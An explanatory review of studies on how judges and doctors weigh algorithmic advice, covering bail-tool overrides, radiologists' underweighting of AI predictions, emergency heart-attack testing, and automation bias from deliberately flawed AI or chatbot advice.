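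These estimates cover all release decisions, not only overrides. They also predate the 2020 bail reform and the current tool, although judges were already receiving recommendations from an older tool. Because the estimates don't correct for the effect of policing on rearrest rates, some of the gap that looks warranted may be unwarranted.

### When unequal overrides correct a score

If a score overstates one group's risk, a judge may have to override it more often for that group to treat people fairly. Suppose a tool recommends bail for everyone it puts at a 30% risk of a new crime, and 100 people from each of two groups receive that score. All 100 people in group A really have a 30% risk, but only 50 in group B do. The other 50 have a 10% risk but have longer records because police patrol their neighborhood heavily.

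A judge who can tell people with a 10% risk from people with a 30% risk releases the 50 low-risk people in group B and sets bail for everyone else with the same score. Her lenient override rate at that score is 50% for group B and zero for group A. Her decisions create no unwarranted disparity, because she sets bail for everyone with a 30% risk and releases everyone with a 10% risk. If she followed the score in every case, she would set bail for the 50 low-risk people in group B but release people in group A with the same true risk.

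To check whether real overrides work this way, researchers need to know whether people from different groups with the same score behave the same way. In New York City, judges were harsher on Black people than the tool recommended, which would correct the tool only if it understated their risk of missing court. There is little sign that it did, since Goh and colleagues cite research that found no link between race and court attendance in the city. But that research covers only people who were released, so it can't show how the people judges jailed would have behaved.

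Overrides may be more likely to correct the tool's errors about gender than about race. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended unconditional release, New York judges granted it to women 17 percentage points more often than to comparable men. If women return to court more reliably than men with the same score, some of this leniency corrects the tool. Otherwise, it is an unwarranted disparity in women's favor.

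### Experiments with known outcomes

Court records can't easily show whether people react differently to the same advice because of a defendant's race. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this online with 554 members of the public. They built a simple risk model with an AUC of 0.67, similar to those of the tools courts use. They chose 500 real defendants whom courts had released, so they knew how each case had turned out.

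Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, including their race, and estimated how likely each one was to miss court or be rearrested. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's prediction. More accurate answers earned more money. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated the influence of the model as

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *t* is the average estimate from people who saw the prediction, *c* is the average from people who did not, and *r* is the prediction itself. If people without the prediction say 40%, the model says 60% and people who see it say 50%, its influence is 0.5. A value of 0 means that people ignored the model, and 1 means that they adopted its prediction.

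When the model's prediction was higher than people's own estimates, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the model did for Black defendants than for white ones. Both figures are relative differences, not percentage points. Showing participants the model's predictions therefore affected Black and white defendants differently, even though the model did not use race.

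Participants didn't have to worry about voters or their reputations, so a need to shield themselves from blame can't explain these results. But judges may react differently. Albright cites Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), a study of how judges sentence relatively poor defendants, as evidence that decision-makers may respond to an algorithm differently depending on a person's socioeconomic status. Race may therefore not be the only characteristic that affects how people use a score.

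### What happens when courts adopt a tool

Most studies have not found that courts become less equal when they adopt risk scores. Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, reviewed 21 American studies of how risk tools affected racial and ethnic disparities in real legal decisions. Ten found that the tool neither created nor worsened disparities, and eight found that it reduced them or would have done so if followed. Three found a disparate impact, meaning that using the tool led to harsher outcomes for one group. In one of those three, the group was white people on probation, who received longer sentences than Black people with similarly low scores.

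In one of the more encouraging studies, Sloan (2020) found that the racial gap in pretrial detention narrowed after a court adopted a pretrial tool. Before then, non-white and Hispanic defendants were 40% more likely than white defendants to be in jail before trial. A tool can make decisions more equal even if judges often override it, as long as their decisions were more unequal without it.

Lawson and colleagues rated only six of the 21 studies as strong, seven as moderate and eight as weak. The weak group included both studies that found harm to Black defendants, one of which was Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 paper on Virginia, and six of the 18 that found no harm. The reviewers thought the best design was to compare disparities before and after a court adopts a tool. Only two of the studies that found no harm both used that design and were rated strong.

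A finding of no effect also doesn't mean that decisions were fair. In seven of the ten studies with that result, racial disparities existed before or after courts adopted the tool, and the tool didn't make them worse. In some courts, disparities may not have changed because judges paid little attention to the scores. Most of the studies didn't measure how closely judges followed the tool, so they can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of judges' overrides.

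## When doctors reject advice that is right

Researchers can study doctors' use of predictions more closely than judges'. They can show many doctors the same X-ray, with or without an AI prediction, and ask specialists to judge every image, so they have an assessment of each case whatever the doctor decides. Such studies suggest that doctors give good predictions too little weight and misjudge how much a prediction adds to what they already know.

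### How to combine an estimate with a prediction

Suppose 20% of patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia. A doctor looks at one patient's image and puts the chance at 50%. She then sees an AI prediction for the same image, which is also 50%. Her new estimate should depend on whether the AI's prediction reflects information she hasn't already taken into account.

The calculation is simplest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. The rule for combining the two estimates comes from Bayes' theorem:

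new odds = own odds × *L*.

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio. It is the share of patients with pneumonia who get this prediction from the AI, divided by the share of patients without pneumonia who get it, counting only patients who look the same to the doctor.

If the AI's evidence is entirely separate from the doctor's, *L* is 4, because the prediction alone would raise an average patient's odds from 1:4 to 1:1. The doctor's estimate should then rise from 50% to 80%, or from odds of 1:1 to 4:1. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow on the lung that she has already noticed, *L* is 1 and she should stay at 50%.

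Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe departures from this rule with two weights:

log(new odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(*L*).

A doctor who follows the rule has *b* = *d* = 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the prediction too little weight relative to her own view, which the researchers call automation neglect. She makes a separate error, signal dependence neglect, if she calculates *L* as though the AI's evidence were independent of hers.

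| How the doctor treats the AI's 50% | Her odds are multiplied by | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As separate evidence, with full weight | 4 | 80% |
| As separate evidence, with half weight (*b* = 0.5) | 2 | 67% |
| As a repeat of what she has already seen | 1 | 50% |

A doctor who ends at 67% has changed her estimate too little if the evidence is separate from her own, and too much if it repeats her own, even though she gave the prediction only half weight.

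Agarwal and colleagues prove that a doctor who only underweights the prediction, and weighs her own evidence correctly, never makes worse decisions for having seen it. She loses some of the benefit, but whenever the prediction changes her decision, the change is in the right direction. But a doctor who ignores the overlap between the prediction and her own evidence can make worse decisions than she would have made without the prediction.

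### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients from Stanford's hospital system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. The study first appeared in 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version.

The radiologists saw the chest X-ray in every case. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which gave four conditions. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. It showed a probability for each possible finding but did not recommend an action, so a radiologist could reject its advice partly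 or completely. For each finding, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The experiment had three versions, because each design has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition. This allows a clean comparison of the conditions, but it cannot show how one person's view of one patient changes.
- The 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.
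- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Nobody could remember a prediction they had not yet seen, but a second look might itself change an answer.

To decide who was right, the researchers had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, assess every case from the image and the history. They counted a finding as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above 50%. This standard is expert opinion and may differ from what was in the patient's chest, but it is available for every patient. The main results held under other standards, including one limited to cases where the specialists' assessment was clear.

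By this standard, the AI's AUC on the two main findings was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own estimates would have had an AUC of 0.88.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates were 18% closer to those predictions but, on average, no more accurate. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI. Seeing the patient's history, however, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

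Outright distrust probably doesn't explain the rejections. The radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output and read about its performance, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Why the AI's help cancelled out

The average effect was about zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when they gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also improved accuracy when radiologists had been unsure, but reduced it when radiologists had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

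Ignoring the overlap between what the AI and the doctor know can produce the losses, though underweighting alone can't. In the pneumonia example, suppose the AI predicts 35% instead of 50%. A doctor who treats this as separate evidence raises her estimate from 50% to 68%, because 35% is well above the average patient's 20%. But she has already seen the shadow, and 35% may be low for patients with such a shadow. If the AI predicts 35% for 10% of the patients with such a shadow who have pneumonia and 20% of those who don't, *L* is one-half and she should lower her estimate to 33%.

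Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' readings by what would happen if the radiologists treated the AI as separate evidence and gave it full weight. They then measured how the AI actually changed the radiologists' average error, the gap between the reported probability and the specialists' verdict.

| Effect of treating the AI as separate evidence | Share of readings | Observed change in error |
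|---|---|---|
| Right direction, by no more than justified | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, but by too much | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost exactly nothing.

The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both errors, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. In the example where both estimates are 50%, a radiologist with these weights would arrive at an estimate of about 59%. That is far too low if the AI's evidence is new and too high if it isn't. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, so it is less secure than the finding that average accuracy did not improve. The radiologists also differed widely, and 48% of them did better with the AI.

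Later work supports the finding of underweighting, though much of it uses the same data. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which the AI gave qualitative recommendations instead of probabilities. Participants again held on to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. The paper also reanalyzes the radiologists' data and finds suggestive evidence of the other patterns of updating it describes. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which also uses these data, found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Experience and skill did not reliably predict who would gain.

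If doctors can't combine the two sources well, a hospital might do better to keep them apart. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with the AI. Very few belonged in the third group. Even when they gave missed diagnoses such extreme weight that radiologists' time hardly mattered, radiologists took part in only 51% of decisions, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, who coauthored the study, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles, in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The calculation used a 2019 image model and radiologists who had only brief experience with it, and better training might change the result.

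### Who gets tested for a heart attack

A radiologist and an image model look at the same picture, but an emergency doctor has much more information that a model lacks, such as how the patient looks, and so may be right to depart from its prediction. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a way to check whether doctors are right to do so, using what later happened to the patients.

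The researchers studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery in 2.9% of visits, either with a stress test or by threading an instrument into the arteries. The researchers trained a model on 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit to predict which tests would lead to a stent or bypass surgery. The doctors never saw these predictions, so the study compares their unaided judgment with the advice a good model would have given.

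Over-testing is the easier error to find, because every tested patient has a result. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. On average, testing cost about $90,000 for each year of life it saved, which many health systems would accept. But it cost $1.35 million per year of life saved for the lowest-risk fifth, and 62% of all tests were in groups where it cost more than $150,000.

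Under-testing is harder to establish because of the selective labels problem. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients with the highest predicted risk, but the untested ones may have been safer than their records suggested, and many clearly were. If the model's predictions had been right for the high-risk patients whom doctors left untested, testing them all would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider that number implausible. When they added electrocardiograms (ECGs), which doctors see but the main model did not use, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors therefore had valuable information that the model lacked, and a hospital that tested everyone the model flagged would have wasted many tests.

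To see whether this information accounts for all the untested patients, the researchers looked for deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and delayed diagnoses of heart damage over the next 30 days, since an untreated blockage tends to cause trouble soon. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so doctors were right about most of them, but it was 8.3% in the two highest bands of predicted risk. The true rate may be higher, because the hospital's records include deaths but miss other events among patients who went elsewhere for care.

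Doctors seem to have missed the danger in these patients, rather than recognising it and judging them too frail for an invasive procedure. Doctors who suspected a heart problem should at least have ordered an ECG or a troponin test (a blood test for damaged heart muscle), since both are cheap and help with care even when surgery is out of the question. Yet among the highest-risk untested patients, 4.3% of those without an ECG and 6.6% of those without a troponin test had one of these events, still well above 2%.

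The last piece of evidence compares shifts whose staff test more with shifts whose staff test less. Patients arrive during one or the other largely by chance. Arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to the health of patients in general. But for the fifth with the highest predicted risk, it lowered the chance of dying within a year by 2.6 percentage points, or about a third, compared with arriving during the lowest-testing shifts.

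A doctor who is paid per test, or who fears missing anything, sets a low cutoff and tests too many people, but she still tests the riskiest ones. The doctors in this hospital both overtested low-risk patients and left high-risk ones untested, so they must also be ranking patients wrongly, like the New York bail judges who failed Rambachan's test. Pressing doctors to test less would not fix the problem, since the low-testing shifts also tested fewer of the patients who needed it.

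Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest two exploratory explanations for the misranking. Doctors seem to judge risk too simply. The statistical model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also overreacted to symptoms typical of a heart attack, above all chest pain, although they mostly gave sensible weight to the facts they did use. The emergency doctor who sent home the 58-year-old with sore ribs was resisting this tendency.

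The size of the under-testing problem is much less certain than its existence. Depending on the assumptions, the missing tests equal between 16% and nearly 100% of the tests the hospital already performs. A second analysis, of 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients nationwide, also found both errors, but it relied on insurance claims and did not compare shifts.

### What emergency doctors know that a bleeding score misses

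Doctors can be less accurate than a score and still know something that would improve it. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues tested whether doctors treating acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel had such knowledge. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score rates these patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood measurements. According to guidelines, a patient who scores 0 or 1 can safely go home.

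The study covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals from 2014 to 2018. Admitting a patient counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days. Selective labels are less of a problem here than in most hospital studies because a specialist usually decided on the treatment, rather than the emergency doctor, and the records show which discharged patients returned.

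| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted among those who needed it | Sent home among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring 2 or more | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring 8 or more | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule makes the most correct decisions but would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care, which no hospital would accept. The guideline rule is a fairer comparison with the doctors. On these rounded figures, it would have avoided about 190 needless admissions but sent home about 15 more patients who needed to stay. It is better than the doctors' decisions unless sending home one such patient is worse than roughly a dozen needless admissions.

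To find out whether the doctors knew anything extra, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. Suppose that one patient in a pair was admitted and needed it, while the other went home and was fine. Swapping the decisions creates two errors. If doctors had no useful information beyond the nine facts, swaps would remove errors about as often as they created them. In 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the results worse and only 2 made them better, which is very unlikely to be chance. (The other swaps changed nothing, usually because both patients had received the same decision.)

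A doctor might ask whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score. No algorithm limited to the nine facts could recover that information, but one with access to more of the record might recover some of it.

Even when doctors know something the algorithm doesn't, they shouldn't necessarily decide every case. In a follow-up study, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted patients into seven groups within which simple statistical models could find no further differences in risk. Doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups, but adding them to the predictions for all patients brought no significant improvement. The gain came from using doctors selectively. One rule let doctors decide only in the group where their judgment added most, and decided the other 86% of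 cases automatically. It needlessly admitted 54% of the patients who could have gone home, compared with the doctors' 77%. But it caught only 97.4% of those who needed care, below the 99% that guidelines expect, so the researchers warn that it may not be suitable for real use.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found a similar pattern when it compared radiologists with eight leading image models on chest X-rays. The radiologists did not consistently beat the models on average, but they could still improve on the models' predictions in some groups of cases.

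### Doctors with a chatbot

Unlike a score, a chatbot gives advice only when the doctor asks for it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, along with their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis without knowing which group a doctor was in.

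The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The review *Augmentation or erosion* notes that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors with the chatbot averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a difference also too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

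Private information can't explain this gap, because the cases were written descriptions. The doctors had no patient to examine and no facts that the chatbot lacked. But the trial doesn't establish that they rejected good advice. They may have overridden the chatbot by dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first idea. Or they may have asked narrow questions and never seen the answer that GPT-4 gave when it worked on the whole case, so they weren't overriding it. The researchers proposed both explanations and tested neither.

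The result also depends on the task. In a second trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors chose next steps, such as tests or treatments, for patients in five written cases. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6 percentage points higher than those without it. *From Tool to Teammate* followed up on the idea that doctors had used the chatbot badly by testing a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis with a doctor.

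All three trials used GPT-4, and current models are far more capable. A stronger model would score higher on its own, but the doctor still has to ask it the right question and recognise when its answer is better than hers. The radiologists, for example, gained nothing on average from an AI that was better than most of them.

### Dismissed alerts

Hospital software also interrupts doctors with warnings about problems such as risky drug combinations or possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often dismiss these alerts within seconds. One good reason to do so, which follows from the rule for combining estimates, is that an alert triggered by a fever the doctor has just recorded may tell her nothing new.

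A high dismissal rate is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment. A high share of appropriate dismissals also reveals little about a doctor's judgment, because a careless doctor can achieve one when most alerts are false. Suppose that a sepsis alert goes off for 100 patients, 10 of whom have sepsis, and a doctor dismisses 90 of the alerts without reading them. On average, 9 of the patients she ignores will have sepsis, so a reviewer who checked the charts would find that 81 of her 90 dismissals, or 90%, were correct. A doctor who read every alert and picked out the right 10 patients would score 100%. To tell careful doctors from careless ones, reviewers need to compare the share of dismissals that were correct with the share of all alerts that were false, and to count the sick patients whose alerts were dismissed.

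## When doctors accept advice that is wrong

A doctor who gives predictions too little weight can still be misled by a bad one. Suppose 20% of a radiologist's patients have pneumonia. She estimates one patient's chance at 60%, and an AI wrongly estimates it at 2%. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence but gives it only half weight, her estimate drops to 30%, and she may send home a patient she would have treated. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong.

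To catch a wrong output, a doctor needs her own view to compare it with, some cue that it is wrong, time to look into the conflict, and a reason to act on what she finds. For example, software might label a chest X-ray "normal" when it shows a small tumour behind the heart. If the doctor reads the label first, she may never form her own view. If she does study the image, the tumour may be too faint to make her doubt the label. If she has doubts, she may have forty more images to read before lunch. And if she decides that the software is wrong, she has to order a scan that she may later need to justify.

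### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors trained to use AI catch a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers offered half the doctors the unaltered recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in the advice for three of the six cases.

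Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The scores for the leading diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%. (These are not shares of correct diagnoses, because the trial's registration on MedPath gives half marks for a reasonable alternative.)

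The average understates the loss in the three cases with flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, that loss was about 28 points. Only about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors never saw the advice.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from flawed advice lowering scores. If doctors working alone would have scored 80%, sound advice raised scores by about 5 points and flawed advice lowered them by about 7. If they would have scored 73%, flawed advice did almost no harm, and nearly all of the gap came from sound advice raising scores.

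The trial also doesn't show whether the doctors deferred to the chatbot because it is a machine. Wrong information from any source, such as a colleague's note, can mislead a doctor. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice and vary only whether they think it comes from a machine or a person. If doctors accepted more errors when they thought the advice came from a machine, they would be deferring to machines, but if the source made no difference, the problem would be bad information in general.

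In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the stated source made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no less likely to rely on it.

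This suggests that wrong advice misleads doctors whoever they think it comes from. But a label captures only part of how machine advice differs from a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software may give its answer before the doctor has formed a view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before making their own judgment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, and also reports a sign of overreliance.

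### Explanations that did not expose a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians are better at noticing an AI system's errors when they are shown how it reached its answer. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

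The biased models relied on misleading shortcuts. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray a model had used. A biased model's heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
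|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The 11.3-point drop is relative to unaided diagnosis, so it directly measures the harm from the wrong advice. The heatmaps may have recovered 2.3 of those points, but the margin of error ranges from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

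A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not why. To catch the biased model, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted bones have no bearing on pneumonia, guess that the model was using them as a sign of age, and discard its prediction. A clinician who saw only that the X-ray was highlighted might have been reassured. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found that doctors reading chest X-rays placed greater simple trust in explanations of the particular case than in explanations of how the AI works in general, whether or not the AI's advice was correct.

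Heatmaps also seem to add little when a model is working properly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps of the areas that influenced the predictions raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

### Experts, novices and errors that are hard to see

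In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience makes doctors hold more firmly to their own judgment. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and showed them suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

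| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were correct, so an ordinary test of the system would not have revealed which readers depended on it. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestions were incorrect. The figures compare readings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, without unaided readings as a baseline, so they exaggerate the harm if correct suggestions improved accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the study used no real AI.

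*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared how nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software that flags possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The software raised at least one false alarm on half the scans. In 30 readings of the falsely flagged spots, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm 19 times without the software, but only 7 times with it. The three most experienced were certain 19 times in both cases. Yet the least experienced also gained the most from relying on the software, finding all the aneurysms with it and 69% without it.

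Experience protected radiology residents even more in a simulation, perhaps because the errors were easier to see. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents written reports of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the report already described what the scan showed. Unlike the mammogram readers, an advanced resident could therefore see the conflict without having to find anything on an image.

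Gaube and colleagues also found that wrong advice reduced accuracy especially sharply in two cases designed around known weaknesses in reading X-rays, such as overlooking disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Doctors who followed wrong advice were often less confident, so some may have sensed a problem without knowing what it was. Individual doctors also differed widely. Among radiologists, 28% were wrong both times they received bad advice and 28% were right both times, compared with 42% and 17% of the other doctors.

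Wrong advice can also harm the accuracy of good readers more than that of weak ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis of older mammography software by Povyakalo and colleagues. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the share found by the six best readers by 14.5 points. When the software fails to mark a cancer, a strong reader who would have found it alone may decide nothing is there, while a weak reader would often have missed it anyway. The paper also cites a population-scale study by Fenton and colleagues, in which mammography had an AUC of 0.871 with such software and 0.919 without it.

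### Wrong reassurance and wrong alarms

A doctor can usually check a false alarm by looking at the place it points to, but to catch false reassurance she has to search the whole image for something the algorithm missed. False reassurance should therefore be harder to catch, though the experiments only partly support this.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays with and without a sham AI that labeled each one "normal" or "abnormal". The AI mislabeled 12 of them. The analysis covers only five readers, because a sixth saw through the cover story. Readers were much less accurate when the AI was wrong, whether it had labeled an abnormal X-ray "normal" or a normal one "abnormal".

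An experiment with a commercial mammography tool gave a different result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 cases without the tool, then again with it at least six weeks later. With the tool, the readers found far fewer of the cancers it missed than they had alone. They did better than they had alone on cases where the tool raised a false alarm.

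| Readers and comparison | Correct when the AI wrongly reassured | Correct when the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues: five radiologists, no AI → wrong AI | 97% → 67% | 49% → 14% |
| AuntMinnie: ten mammogram readers, no AI → wrong AI | 71% → 39% | 21% → 39% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents, right AI → wrong AI | 92% → 48% | 76% → 48% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents, right AI → wrong AI | 88% → 96% | 92% → 92% |

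The mammogram readers may have resisted false alarms because of how the tool presented them. The sham AI labeled the whole image "abnormal", while the mammography tool marked particular spots and gave each a score out of 100. On one normal mammogram, it marked three spots with scores of 10 or 35. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged that mammogram when reading alone, but only two did so with the tool. They may have taken the low scores to mean that there was little to worry about. Seeing the images a second time may also have helped.

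Eye-tracking showed that on cancers the tool had missed, readers paused on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and each pause was slightly shorter. These differences are small next to the drop of 32 percentage points in the share of cancers found. Readers may have looked at some of the tumours but dismissed them, falsely reassured because the tool had not marked them.

### Time, and a reason to disagree

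Software may save doctors time on images that need a longer look. The readers in the aneurysm study took 136 seconds per scan with AI and 179 without it, and some told Kim and colleagues that it encouraged complacency. In the Nottingham experiment, mammograms with four or more marks took 34 seconds and those with none took 25. Doctors therefore spend longer where the software has found something, and they may pass quickly over an image with a cancer that it missed. More time would not solve the whole problem, since the doctors in the chatbot trial had more than 12 minutes for each case.

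A doctor who notices an error may still find it safer to follow the advice. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm flagged by AI even if they doubted it was real. Another said that AI findings unsettle the doctors who refer patients, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with the AI. Judges have a similar incentive to follow advice to detain someone, since a needless detention rarely leads to criticism.

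Bernstein and colleagues tested this pressure by telling radiologists in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file and in others that it would be deleted. Radiologists accepted 86.0% of false alarms when the result would be kept and 80.5% when it would be deleted. For missed cancers the figures were 33.0% and 26.7%, but that difference could be due to chance. The cases were old and nobody could sue, so the pressure in a hospital may be stronger.

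Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. The results on record-keeping suggest that this depends on what users expect to have to explain. A radiologist who expects questions about her reasoning has a reason to check the image carefully, but if she expects to be asked why she contradicted the computer, she has a reason to agree with it.

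### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A better system makes fewer errors, but doctors are likely to catch a smaller share of them, partly because they watch it less closely. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, and that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI is rarely wrong.

Even a doctor who never loses concentration can have trouble telling when an AI is wrong. Suppose that she and the AI each answer yes or no, that she is right 90% of the time and the AI 99%, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the AI will be wrong in 10, and she will disagree with it in 9 of those. She will also disagree with it in 99 cases where she is wrong. If she knows only that they disagree, the chance that the AI is wrong is 9 in 108.

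| AI is right in | When they disagree, the AI is wrong in |
|---|---|
| 70% of cases | 79% |
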